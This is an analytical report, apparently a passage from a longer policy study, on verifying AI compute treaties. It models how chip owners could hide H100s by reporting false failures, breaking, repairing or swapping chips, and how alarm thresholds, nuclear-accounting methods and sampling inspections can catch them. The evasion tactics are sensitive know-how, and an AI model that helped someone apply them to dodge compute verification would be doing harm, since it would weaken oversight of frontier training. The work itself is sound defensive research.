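Suppose instead that 9% of the fleet really fails each year, the rate people quote from the Llama 3 run, and that the verifier accepts exactly 9%. The owner has no room to report false failures. If it breaks another 3,000 chips on purpose, its failure rate rises to 12%. If the verifier bases each owner's allowance on that owner's failures the year before, it would accept 12,000 failures the next year. About 9,000 of those would be genuine, so about 3,000 could be false.

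The owner has to break chips only once. In the second year, it can report false failures in place of the broken chips to reach 12,000 again, which keeps the allowance at 12% for the third year, and so on.

But the owner could instead have reported false failures in the first year. A false failure raises the recorded failure rate as much as a real one, and the owner keeps the chip. Breaking chips makes sense only if the verifier checks failures more closely in the first year than in later years, which is quite plausible. A report of 12,000 failures against an allowance of 9,000 would trigger an inspection, and the inspectors would find 12,000 dead chips. They might then accept the new rate and not inspect again as long as later reports stayed below it. A verifier can prevent this by leaving any unexplained jump out of the record.

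The sacrifice takes a while to pay for itself. If the owner breaks S chips over the first year and doesn't replace them, then T years after the end of that year:

permitted computing lost = S ÷ 2 + S × T chip-years

hidden computing gained = S × T² ÷ 2 chip-years

The two are equal when T = 1 + √2, or about 2.4 years. An evader that valued an hour of prohibited training twice as much as an hour of permitted work would break even after about 1.4 years.

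An owner that replaces the chips loses money instead of computing time. At $25,000 per H100, replacing 3,000 broken chips costs $75 million. To keep its declared fleet at full size, the owner must also replace the chips it hides. It would therefore buy 6,000 chips to gain its first 3,000 hidden ones, which is $50,000 per hidden chip. After three years of false failures, the average cost per hidden chip would fall to about $33,000.

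Smuggled chips cost about the same. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists three deals in which resellers charged $48,000 to $52,000 per chip, though these prices may include servers. It also estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. As long as a black market of that size exists, an evader that can buy from it has little reason to break its own chips.

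The owner might reduce the cost by breaking its least valuable chips. According to resellers cited in *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted*, an H100 keeps 75% to 85% of its price for two years, though a Princeton research center doubts that the market could absorb many at that price. Some companies reportedly replace their racks every three years, and they would lose much less money by breaking chips they were about to retire. A verifier could set separate allowances by chip model and age, so that breaking old chips would make no room for hiding new ones.

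### How the choice of record changes the price

The next table compares five ways of setting the allowance, again with a true failure rate of 9%. The last two columns show what it would take to make room for 160 false failures in a year, which is enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Basis for the allowance | Room in the first year after breaking 3,000 chips | Room in the second year | Chips to break for 160 false failures | Replacement cost |
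|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party's own rate last year | 3,000 | 3,000 | 160 | $4 million |
| Party's own average over three years | 1,000 | 1,333 | 480 | $12 million |
| Party's own lowest rate in three years | 0 | 0 | 480, over three years | $12 million |
| Pool in which the party holds a tenth of the chips | 300 | 30 | 1,600 | $40 million |
| Rate fixed in advance | 0 | 0 | Impossible | None |

Averaging over three years limits the room to 1,000 at first, but it eventually settles at about 1,500 a year, again without any more breaking. Using the lowest of the three years is stricter, because the owner would have to exceed its allowance three years in a row. It would also be harder on honest parties, whose rates vary by chance.

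In a pool, the broken chips raise the allowance for everyone. A party with a tenth of the chips gets a tenth of the extra room, and the rest goes to other parties, including its rivals. Because its 300 false failures then raise the pooled rate only slightly, it has room for 30 the year after and 3 the year after that. In general, a party with a share s of the pool that breaks S chips can eventually hide:

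S × (s + s² + s³ + …) = S × s ÷ (1 − s) chips

If an owner with a tenth of the pool breaks 3,000 chips, it can hide only 333 in total, so it always loses more computing power than it hides. An owner with half of the pool eventually hides as many chips as it breaks. One with 72%, the US share of compute shipped since 2022 by Bogaart and colleagues' count, would hide about 7,700 chips by breaking 3,000. A pool is therefore weak protection against its largest member, or against a government that directs several of the firms in it.

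A verifier could avoid the problem by basing each party's allowance only on other parties' chip failures. A party would then gain nothing by breaking its own chips, unless another party did the same in return. The allowance would still adjust as chips became more or less reliable. This method requires other parties with similar hardware, so it would work poorly for a country that mostly used chips it made itself, or one that owned most of the world's chips.

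A fixed failure rate is the simplest defense, but if the verifier sets it too high, a party can report working chips as failed and hide them every year without breaking any.

Carbon markets offer some evidence of how owners respond to allowances. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 produce a potent greenhouse gas, HFC-23, as waste. A United Nations scheme gave them credits for destroying it, up to a limit based partly on each factory's past ratio of waste to product. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) examined 163 monitoring reports and found 11 factories that kept this ratio at or just above the limit. The ratio had varied much more at most factories before the scheme. Two factories ran at significantly lower ratios when they could not earn credits.

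The record behind those factories' allowance dated from before the scheme, so they were filling the allowance rather than inflating the record. A case from Russia is closer to breaking chips. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined plants that could earn credits for destroying waste gases. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports the paper's finding that two plants generated far more of the gases after crediting began in 2008.

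A verifier should therefore expect some parties to report as many failures as it will accept. If each party's allowance is based on its own past failures, a party that reports fewer loses part of next year's allowance, so an allowance that starts too high might never come down. Carbon Market Watch proposed replacing the factories' historical ratios with a cap of at most 1%, because one factory had reached 1.1% when no credits were available. For chips, the equivalent would be to base the allowance on the most reliable fleets.

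### Damage that can be repaired

An evader would lose less by breaking chips if it could repair them after withdrawal. Doing so would create no extra room, because the withdrawals would still count toward the allowance. The advantage is that a chip awaiting repair would fail an inspector's test, whereas a working chip would pass.

NVIDIA reportedly recovers 60% of returned units. If the evader could do the same with its damaged chips, withdrawing 3,000 in a year would yield 1,800 hidden ones. These would supply up to 900 chip-years in the first year, or 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 1,500 chip-years from 3,000 chips that never broke. The time needed for repairs would reduce the 900 chip-years.

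The 60% may be a poor guide to what an evader could achieve. According to *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted*, about 90% of NVIDIA's repairs are remanufacturing, in which contractors apply design changes or recalls to many units at once. Some of those units may never have failed. The primer also quotes Ben Kaczer, a reliability physicist at the Belgian research institute imec, as saying that an H100 can't be repaired once it shows signs of failure. The contractors fix only the circuit board, connectors and power supply around it.

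Independent repair firms are more optimistic about repair. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, July 2025), a Reuters story, describes around a dozen Chinese firms that repair NVIDIA chips despite a US ban on exporting them to China. One firm said it repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for each. Another said it can repair up to 200 a month, at about 10% of the original price. Their services include repairing memory faults, which is hard to reconcile with the account from NVIDIA's side. The story gives no success rate, and NVIDIA says that using restricted products without its approved support makes no technical or economic sense.

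At the first firm's prices, repairing 3,000 chips would cost $4 million to $8 million, about a tenth of the cost of replacing them. Repairing them all within a year would mean 250 repairs a month, half of that firm's stated capacity. Repair capacity would therefore not stop an evader if enough of the faults were repairable.

But an evader with access to such a firm has little need to break chips, because it could repair ones that failed naturally. At a true failure rate of 9% and the same 60% recovery, natural failures would yield 5,400 working chips a year, three times as many as the 3,000 deliberately damaged chips would yield. Deliberate damage would be worthwhile mainly if natural failures were rare or if the evader could cause faults that were much easier to repair than natural ones.

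Repair at this scale leaves signs outside the data center, such as shipments of dead modules, orders for parts and a place to test repaired chips. The larger firm in the Reuters story has a test room that can hold 256 servers. At eight chips per server, that would be 2,048 chips, far above the draft treaty's limit for an unregistered site. The verifier could require repair firms to register too, and to record the serial number of every chip they fix. It could also prevent repairs by taking dead chips into custody before the evader can send them out.

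### Using dead chips as cover

An owner might also break chips to make a few false failures harder to find, but this is expensive and gains very little. Suppose it reports 300 false failures along with 9,000 genuine ones, so 3.2% of the reports are false. Breaking 3,000 more chips lowers that share to 2.4%. If the verifier tests a fixed number of failed chips, the expected number of false failures in its sample drops by a quarter. If it tests a fixed percentage, the expected number doesn't change.

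The extra failures would attract attention. If chips failed independently, a fleet that normally loses 9,000 a year would usually stay within about 90 of that number, so 3,000 extra failures would be over 30 times the usual variation. A defective batch of chips could innocently explain the increase, but other owners of chips from that batch should then report similar losses.

The mix of faults could also look suspicious. In the Llama 3 run, faults in the GPU outnumbered faults in its memory by about two to one. Chips also fail naturally at different ages, because each one starts out slightly different and ages differently, so a cluster of similar faults in chips of the same age would need an explanation. Kaczer believes that chips like NVIDIA's already contain sensors that track their aging, and imec is developing one that can detect tampering. If the verifier could read the aging sensor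 after a chip failed, it might find that a supposedly worn-out chip had hardly been used.

Warranty claims provide another check. NVIDIA usually replaces defective chips under warranty, which normally lasts three years, and gives the customer ten days to send back the broken one. An owner that hid 3,000 working chips would have no broken chips to return, and giving up the free replacements would cost it $75 million. An owner that really broke 3,000 chips could try to claim replacements, but NVIDIA's contractors would then examine the broken ones. The claims would equal about 8% of the $957 million that NVIDIA paid out in its 2026 fiscal year, so NVIDIA would probably want to know why so many chips had failed. This check doesn't work for restricted chips in China, because NVIDIA can't legally repair or replace them there.

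Substitution is cheaper than breaking valuable chips on purpose. The owner keeps the working chip and shows the inspector some other dead hardware in its place. Reporting the chip as failed makes this easier, because the inspector expects a dead chip and can't expose a fake by switching it on. The inspector has to establish which chip it is, and a label on the case isn't enough to do that.

The closest documented case involves smuggling. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a March 2026 indictment of three people accused of diverting servers with NVIDIA chips to China. Prosecutors allege that they staged thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses for an audit by the manufacturer and reused some for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. A front company had bought about $2.5 billion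 worth of servers. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that one defendant, a contractor accused of helping to stage the replicas, pleaded guilty to four counts in October. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another defendant, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges.

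Those servers were supposed to be intact and in storage, so switching a few on would have exposed the replicas. If the owner had reported them as failed, that test would have proved nothing. Surveillance cameras also recorded two people preparing the replicas.

Warranty fraud against Apple shows that a company can badly underestimate false returns. AppleInsider's *Rampant Chinese iPhone repair fraud forced Apple to develop countermeasures*, which draws on unnamed sources, describes gangs that removed valuable parts from working iPhones, put in fakes and returned the phones as broken. The first sign was a jump in claims at Apple's store in Shenzhen, which in May 2013 logged more than 2,000 a week, the most of any Apple store. Apple first estimated from anecdotes that 10% of claims were fraudulent. A data scientist then found that over 60% of replaced phones in China moved to a new customer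 account, which was unusual for a genuine replacement.

Apple gave its shops diagnostic software to detect fake parts, and the gangs responded by returning phones that wouldn't turn on. Sending returns to separate inspection centers worked better, and fraud eventually fell to about 20% of claims. Apple also began checking whether a returned phone's serial number was still in use on another phone. A verifier could use attestations to make the same check on returned chips, although an evader would presumably keep its hidden chips from sending any.

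At least one such fraud involved as many devices as an evader would need to pass off as dead chips over two years, at 3,000 a year. Two men went to prison for their part in a scheme that submitted more than 6,000 counterfeit iPhones with false serial numbers between May 2017 and September 2019, according to the US Department of Justice's *Multimillion Dollar Scheme to Defraud Apple Inc. out of 6,000 iPhones*. Apple lost over $2.5 million, or roughly $400 per phone. An H100 costs about 60 times as much, which gives an evader a stronger motive but also justifies inspecting each chip much more carefully.

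## How alarm thresholds limit the number of false failures

A verifier that doesn't examine failed chips can judge only by the number of reported failures. Its alarm threshold has to be high enough to allow for an honest party's bad luck, so an evader can report some working chips as failed without setting off the alarm.

The verifier can raise a false alarm, by investigating an honest party that had unusually many chip failures in a year, or miss a diversion, by leaving alone a party that reported working chips as failed. A higher alarm threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed diversions. Nuclear inspectors have worked with this trade-off for decades. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommend at least a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion, with a false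 alarm rate below 5%.

### What a count can detect on its own

Take the fleet of 100,000 H100s again, and suppose the verifier knows that 9% of them genuinely fail each year. The average is then 9,000 failures. If chips fail independently, the standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually strays from its average, is about the square root of 9,000, or 95. (It is nearer 90 if nobody replaces the failed chips.)

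A count that varies like this stays below its average plus 1.645 standard deviations in 95% of years. A verifier willing to accept a 5% false alarm rate would therefore set:

alarm threshold = 9,000 + 1.645 × 95 ≈ 9,156

An evader that adds 156 false failures raises its own average to the threshold, so the alarm goes off half the time. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the average has to be another 1.645 standard deviations higher:

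reliably detectable false failures = 3.29 × 95 ≈ 310

*Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, derives the same factor of 3.29 for missing plutonium. For smaller diversions, it gives a 26% chance of setting off the alarm at one standard deviation (here 95 chips) and a 64% chance at two.

The 160 false failures needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year would go unnoticed about half the time. The verifier could detect them reliably only if the fleet had no more than about 26,000 chips at a 9% failure rate, or about 79,000 at 3%.

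These odds assume that the evader decides in advance how many false failures to report. A cautious evader, which Shavit calls a "covert adversary", would do better to wait, because it knows which of its failures are genuine. If 8,950 chips had really failed by the end of December, it could report another 206 and stop exactly at the threshold. On average, it could report about 160 false failures a year without setting off the alarm. The verifier could keep the threshold secret, though the parties to a treaty might insist on knowing it. The verifier could also look for owners whose reported failures total just below the threshold every year.

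The allowance for chance adds to any error in the accepted failure rate. If the true rate were 3% and the accepted rate 9%, the error would allow 6,000 false failures, and the allowance for chance would add 156 more.

### When the true rate is uncertain

A verifier that knows its estimate may be wrong has to raise the threshold further. Suppose the estimate of 9% is uncertain by a tenth of its value (one standard deviation), so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true rate is between 8.1% and 9.9%. An error of that size changes the expected number of failures by 900. Independent errors combine through their squares:

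total standard deviation = √(95² + 900²) ≈ 905

alarm threshold = 9,000 + 1.645 × 905 ≈ 10,500

reliably detectable false failures = 3.29 × 905 ≈ 3,000

This is nearly ten times the previous figure, and almost all of it comes from uncertainty about the failure rate. Keeping the threshold at 9,156 wouldn't solve the problem, because honest fleets would then set off the alarm 43% of the time, and a fleet with a true failure rate of 9.9% would set it off practically every year.

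The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) distinguishes random errors, which shrink when inspectors repeat a measurement, from systematic errors, which don't. Chance variation in chip failures is random. A wrong estimate of the failure rate is systematic, because it affects every chip in the same direction. A larger fleet therefore reduces the first error in relative terms and leaves the second unchanged:

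| Declared fleet | Expected failures | Detectable false failures, rate known exactly | Detectable false failures, rate known to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 900 | 99 (1.0% of the fleet) | 310 (3.1%) |
| 100,000 | 9,000 | 310 (0.3%) | 3,000 (3.0%) |
| 1,000,000 | 90,000 | 990 (0.1%) | 30,000 (3.0%) |

The absolute number of false failures that could go undetected still grows in both columns. Even a verifier who knew the failure rate exactly could easily miss several hundred false failures among a million chips.

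An uncertainty of 10% is optimistic on present evidence, since replacement rates differed threefold between Meta's two research clusters. If the verifier knew the rate only to within 30%, it could not reliably detect false failures until there were about 8,900 of them, nearly as many as the genuine ones.

In principle, a verifier can learn a fleet's failure rate fairly quickly. The statistical uncertainty is about 10% after it has confirmed 100 genuine failures, and 1% after 10,000. But this measures the rate only for the period it observed, and new chip models, heavier use or a change in the owner's repair policy could easily move the true rate by more than 10%.

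False failures are easier to detect when chips are reliable. At a true failure rate of 3%, the verifier could detect as few as about 180 false failures if it knew the rate exactly, and as few as 1,000 if it knew the rate to within 10%.

Outages are harder to judge by their total because the normal level is less stable. The monthly rate of interruptions in Meta's larger research cluster varied sevenfold. If a verifier expected 1% downtime and knew that figure only to within 30%, it could reliably detect false outages only when they roughly doubled total downtime. In the example fleet, doubling would add 1,000 chip-years of downtime a year.

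### Failures that come in groups

The square-root rule assumes that chips fail independently. If they fail in groups of equal size instead, the standard deviation is multiplied by the square root of the group size. The next table shows this effect for the example fleet, keeping the average at 9,000 failures a year.

| How chips fail | Standard deviation | Detectable false failures |
|---|---|---|
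| Independently | 95 | 310 |
| In servers of 8 | 270 | 880 |
| In racks of 72 | 800 | 2,600 |
| Independently, with the rate known to within 10% | 905 | 3,000 |
| In racks of 72, with the rate known to within 10% | 1,200 | 4,000 |

The two rack cases are extremes. Operators may take a whole rack offline for a repair, but they would rarely scrap all 72 chips in it. Most withdrawals probably involve single chips, though a flood, power fault or defective batch occasionally destroys many at once.

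A verifier can investigate those occasional events separately and leave them out of the annual count, as it might if 72 chips in one rack failed on the same day. The count then varies less, and an evader can't use one large accident to explain an unusually high total. Slight dependence among thousands of failures is harder to remove because there is no single incident to investigate, for example when a hot summer or a firmware update raises every chip's failure rate by 5%.

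### One account or many

Suppose 100 firms in a country each have 10,000 chips with a known failure rate of 9%. Each firm should report 900 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 30, so the verifier can reliably detect about 99 false failures in each firm's account, or 9,900 across all the firms. If the verifier instead treats the million chips as one account, the standard deviation is 300 and it can reliably detect about 990 false failures in total.

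The tenfold difference arises because the firms' good and bad years partly cancel out in a single account. Separate accounts give each firm its own allowance for bad luck, though only a few will need it in any year. A government that controlled all 100 firms could use all of these allowances by having each firm track its genuine failures and add false ones up to its threshold. Together, the firms could then report about 5,000 false failures a year without triggering an alarm, compared with about 500 under a single account.

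A verifier should still test each firm's account separately. If one firm reported 500 false failures and the other 99 were honest, the pooled test would miss it about half the time. In the firm's own account, the total would rise from 900 to 1,400, almost 17 standard deviations above normal. The two tests use the same reports, so running both takes almost no extra work. The verifier only has to lower the chance of a false alarm in each test slightly to keep the overall rate at 5%.

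Pooling helps much less when the failure rate is uncertain. If the estimated rate may be wrong by 10% in the same direction for every firm, the smallest total number of false failures the verifier can reliably detect is about 31,000 using separate accounts and 30,000 using the pool. Pooling regains its advantage only if the errors differ from firm to firm; if the 10% errors were independent, the pooled figure would fall to about 3,100. But firms that buy the same chips from the same supplier are likely to share much of the error.

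### Monthly, annual and longer tests

An annual count of reported failures can come after hidden chips have already done a large amount of computation. Once running, 3,000 hidden H100s would take ten days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and about 14 weeks to perform 10²⁵. A verifier that checked the count every month would notice sooner if many chips were suddenly withdrawn.

Checking more often creates more opportunities for false alarms. With a 5% false alarm rate each month, an honest party would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To keep the annual chance at 5%, the verifier has to cut the monthly rate to about 0.4%, which puts the threshold at 822 failures in a month when it expects 750. For the example fleet, with the true rate known exactly, the results are:

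| Test | Detectable false failures, all in one month | Detectable false failures, spread evenly over the year | When the alarm comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual total | 310 | 310 | End of the year |
| Twelve separate monthly totals | 120 | 610 | End of the month in which the count is too high |

Monthly tests are better than a test of the annual total at catching sudden diversion, but worse at catching slow diversion. If an evader spread 310 false failures evenly over the year, it would add about 26 a month. The monthly tests would catch it 43% of the time, compared with 95% for the annual test.

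Nuclear inspectors face the same choice. A 1982 IAEA report, quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, found that the problem is eased because no check has to be both quick and precise. A sudden diversion must be detected quickly but involves enough material for a rough check to find it, while a slow diversion requires a precise check but leaves time to make one. A chip verifier could similarly run a monthly test with a high threshold and an annual test with a lower one.

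The verifier could also keep a running total of failures over several years. Random variation in genuine failures tends to cancel out over time, while false failures accumulate. After five years, the verifier could reliably detect an evader that had added about 140 false failures a year, less than half the number needed for reliable detection after one year. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a refinement called Page's test, which checks for an upward trend in the running total and gives recent results more weight. Inspectors can tune it to catch either sudden or slow diversions, but no single test is best for every kind.

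However, running totals don't keep up with the growth in hidden compute. At 140 false failures a year, the evader would have 700 hidden chips after five years. Those chips would have supplied about 1,750 chip-years, more than twice what a 10²⁵ FLOP run needs. A running total also doesn't correct an accepted failure rate that is wrong, because an error of 900 failures a year adds up to 4,500 over five years.

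One remedy is to compare each fleet with its own past. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that plutonium inspectors can record a plant's discrepancies while they are sure nobody is diverting material, then look for departures from that baseline. This removes any systematic error that stays constant. An operator could spoil the baseline by randomly adding and removing material while inspectors are recording the discrepancies, much as a chip owner could inflate its failure record. The IAEA planned to compare suspicious plants with similar ones in other countries, but very few existed. A verifier of AI chips would have far more fleets to compare.

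### The price of a stricter threshold

A verifier can detect smaller diversions by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. The next table shows the trade-off for 100 honest fleets of 100,000 chips each. The last two columns give the number of false failures that the verifier has a 95% chance of detecting in any one fleet.

| Threshold above the expected count | False alarms per year | Detectable, rate known exactly | Detectable, rate known to within 10% |
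|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 standard deviations | 1 | 380 | 3,600 |
| 1.645 | 5 | 310 | 3,000 |
| 0.823 | 21 | 230 | 2,200 |
| 0 | 50 | 160 | 1,500 |

Halving the usual threshold causes 16 more needless investigations a year but reduces the detectable number by only a quarter. If inspectors examined every failed chip in the fleet during each investigation, they would examine about 150,000 more chips a year. Reducing the uncertainty in the failure rate from 10% to 1% would lower the detectable number much further, from 3,000 to 430, with no extra false alarms.

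The false alarms might also come in bursts. If the accepted failure rate were too low for a popular chip model, most of its owners would exceed their thresholds in the same year. The verifier would probably realize its mistake, but the alarms would not distinguish an evader from the other owners.

Whether a stricter threshold is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. In 1995, some nuclear experts were considering false alarm rates of 20% or 30% for the plants that are hardest to safeguard. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that an alarm at that level would only lead inspectors to search harder for an explanation and need not cause a diplomatic crisis. It also warns that frequent alarms could make inspectors careless and the system less sensitive. Kuperman and colleagues add that operators have in the past responded to frequent false alarms by ignoring them or even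 switching off the detection system.

In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) argues that inspectors should tolerate more false alarms, just as airline passengers have accepted stricter screening since the attacks of September 11, 2001. The comparison works best if each alarm is quick to resolve. A passenger who sets off a metal detector loses a few minutes, but some disputes over missing plutonium have lasted for years.

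### The precedent of missing plutonium

Nuclear accounting is the closest tested precedent for judging losses by a threshold. The IAEA has used it at plants that handle nuclear material as powders or liquids, where nobody can count separate objects. At the end of each accounting period, the operator measures what is there and compares it with the books:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

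The result at such a plant is rarely zero, even if nobody has taken anything, because instruments are imprecise and material sticks to pipes or ends up in waste that is hard to measure. Inspectors have to decide whether the discrepancy is too large for these causes to explain. Their benchmark is the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive (8 kilograms for plutonium).

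The hardest cases are large reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined the plans for one at Rokkasho in Japan, designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year. As Lyman recounts, Miller took the standard measurement error of 1% and found that annual accounting could reliably detect only a loss of 246 kilograms or more:

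3.29 × 1% × about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium a year ≈ 246 kilograms

That is over 30 significant quantities. If someone took 8 kilograms, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. Better instruments have not solved the problem, and the IAEA's 2022 glossary still lists an expected error of 1% for plutonium reprocessing.

The IAEA acknowledged that it could not meet its detection goal at such plants, and for a time it used a looser goal based on what accounting could achieve. Kuperman and colleagues object that this changed the standard to suit the system. The IAEA phased out the looser goal by 1991, and Lyman says that dropping it could be seen as a way to conceal how poor the accounting was.

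Defenders of the system reply that accounting is only one part of it. *Data: Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*, by the Japanese group CNIC, notes the government's argument that surveillance and seals also protect the material. Thieves would have to get the plutonium out, which early in the process could mean draining thousands of liters of radioactive solution. Kuperman and colleagues answer that cameras and seals can't cover all the pipes, valves and tanks in a reprocessing plant.

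More frequent accounting can detect smaller losses. Miller calculated that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of one significant quantity. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators would have to estimate much of the material while the plant was running. The Office of Technology Assessment cites one study that put the detection limit of such methods at about 17 kilograms for a sudden diversion and 24 for a slow one. These limits are far below 246 kilograms, but they still amount to two or three significant quantities.

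Actual discrepancies have been slow to resolve. By 1994, a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan had about 69 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for, which the operator believed was stuck inside its equipment. The instrument used to measure plutonium inside the equipment had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kilograms, so it couldn't rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. The operator refused to cut the equipment open until a campaign group publicized the dispute. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and by late 1996 it had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kilograms.

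At the Thorp plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Accounting gave the first sign of the leak, but only eight months after it began. In 2001, the company and its European inspectors had said that near-real-time accounting was fully operational at the plant. Lyman calls this a bluff. Nobody was trying to hide the leak, so the case is a warning about relying on frequent tests that seem good in theory.

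### Why chips are different

The number of false failures that would matter depends on the training limit, so an agreement on AI would have no single significant quantity. For the example fleet, the number would be 160 a year under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,600 under a limit of 10²⁵. If the failure rate is known to within 10%, the smallest detectable number is 3,000, about 19 times the number that would matter under the 10²⁴ limit and twice the number under the 10²⁵ limit. Counting failures would therefore be nearly as inadequate under the 10²⁴ limit as annual accounting was for Rokkasho.

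But the verifier has options that plutonium inspectors lack, because chips are separate objects with serial numbers. The IAEA treats nuclear material in separate items, such as fuel assemblies, differently from powders and liquids. For these items, the material unaccounted for should be zero, and inspectors should investigate any other result as a sign of a problem. A verifier can apply the same rule to chips. If a register lists 100,000 chips and inspectors can find only 99,999, measurement error can't explain the difference. Counting is also quick, so the verifier doesn't have to shut down a data center for a week to update its records.

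A false failure gets around this rule because the register still balances once the owner records the chip as failed. The IAEA's glossary describes a similar trick, in which an operator overstates how much material it has discarded. The IAEA treats this as falsifying records, and its inspectors look for it by measuring the material themselves and comparing the result with the operator's figures.

A chip owner that reports false failures has one advantage over a plutonium thief. It knows how many chips have really failed, so it can add only as many false reports as will fit under the alarm threshold. Anyone who takes plutonium risks a larger discrepancy than expected, because even the plant operator can't know exactly how the measurement errors will turn out. The verifier can remove the chip owner's advantage only by finding out for itself which of the reported chips are dead.

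## What inspecting failed chips does to the margin

An evader can't train on a chip while an inspector has it. If a party has to hand over the chips it reports as failed, the verifier no longer needs to know how many should have failed.

### Sampling the whole fleet

Shavit derives how many chips a verifier has to inspect to catch a prohibited training run. The inspector looks for one of the saved fingerprints, or snapshots, of the model in training. In each monitoring period, the verifier draws at least s chips at random:

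s = [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

- p is the desired probability of catching the run.
- H is the size of the run in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the owner has.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day.
- Tₘ is the length of the monitoring period in days.

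H ÷ (a × T) is the number of chips the run needs, and dividing it by C gives their share of the fleet. The term with e is the chance that a chip in the run has saved at least one snapshot. With a snapshot every ten days and a 30-day monitoring period, that chance is 95%. The last factor reduces the sample for long runs, because the verifier draws several times during them.

The next table shows two of Shavit's examples, with a 90% chance of detection and H100s running at full speed. PaLM is a Google language model, and Chinchilla-280B is a projected model with 280 billion parameters.

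| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed to finish in a year | Inspections per year, 1,000 chips | Inspections per year, 100,000 chips | Inspections per year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |

The owner of 100,000 chips would have to show inspectors about 3% of them each year to rule out a run the size of PaLM's. Ruling out the larger run takes a quarter as many inspections, because that run uses nearly four times as many chips. The same formula gives about 7,600 inspections a year for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

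These figures assume that the verifier could draw any chip in the run. A falsely withdrawn chip is no longer on the register, so the verifier could not draw it unless failed chips stayed on the register. The verifier may also be unable to retrieve snapshots from a dead chip, unless the chip had already sent them to the verifier's server.

### Sampling only the failed chips

Baker uses a simpler version of the formula that ignores snapshots:

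inspections = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M ÷ N)

N is the number of items in the pile and M is the number that would reveal a violation. Baker applies the rule to the whole stock of chips, but it also works for a pile of reported failures. Suppose 9,000 chips in the example fleet of 100,000 H100s really fail in a year and the evader adds 300 false failures. For a 90% chance of drawing at least one false failure, the verifier needs:

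log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − 300 ÷ 9,300) ≈ 71 inspections

Drawing from all 100,000 chips would take 767 inspections, because the same 300 chips would be a much smaller share of the pile.

The table compares sampling with the count-based alarm, assuming that the verifier knows the true failure rate to within 10% and accepts a 5% false alarm rate.

| False failures | Reported failures | Inspections for a 90% chance of finding one | Chance that the count raises an alarm |
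|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9,016 | 1,297 | 5% |
| 160 | 9,160 | 131 | 7% |
| 300 | 9,300 | 71 | 9% |
| 1,800 | 10,800 | 13 | 63% |

With 300 false failures, the failure count has a 9% chance of setting off the alarm. That makes it almost worthless as a test, because the alarm would go off 5% of the time even if every failure were real. If the verifier knew the failure rate exactly, the count would catch the false failures more than 90% of the time. Inspecting a sample of the failed chips works about as well without that knowledge, and identifies which chip to investigate.

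Sampling requires more inspections when the evader hides only a few chips. Within a year, sixteen false withdrawals are enough to reach the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training of existing models, and finding one of them takes over 1,000 inspections. The verifier might then prefer to inspect every failed chip. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so nine inspectors could cover all 9,000 failures.

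### Missing, working and swapped chips

The figure of 71 is based on the assumptions that a missing chip counts as a finding, that an inspector can tell a dead chip from a working one, and that the owner can't pass off one chip as another.

If an inspector asks for a hidden chip, the owner will probably claim to have lost it. A verifier that accepted this excuse would find no hidden chips, however many it sampled. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a custody record that makes the latest holder responsible for any diverted chip. Under such a rule, the owner would have to account for the missing chip.

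But honest owners also lose chips. If 1% of the genuinely failed chips were missing, a sample of 71 would include at least one of them about half the time. The verifier therefore has to treat a single missing chip as a reason to search, and must judge the owner by how many are missing. In the example, drawing 195 chips and raising the alarm if at least five were missing would catch 300 false failures about 90% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest owner less than 5% of the time. Allowing for honest losses nearly triples the number of inspections, but the number is still small.

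Telling a dead chip from a working one can be hard because some faults appear only after hours of heavy use. A chip that passes a short test may have been crashing in its rack every week. If the test recognized only half of the working chips, the verifier would need 142 inspections instead of 71.

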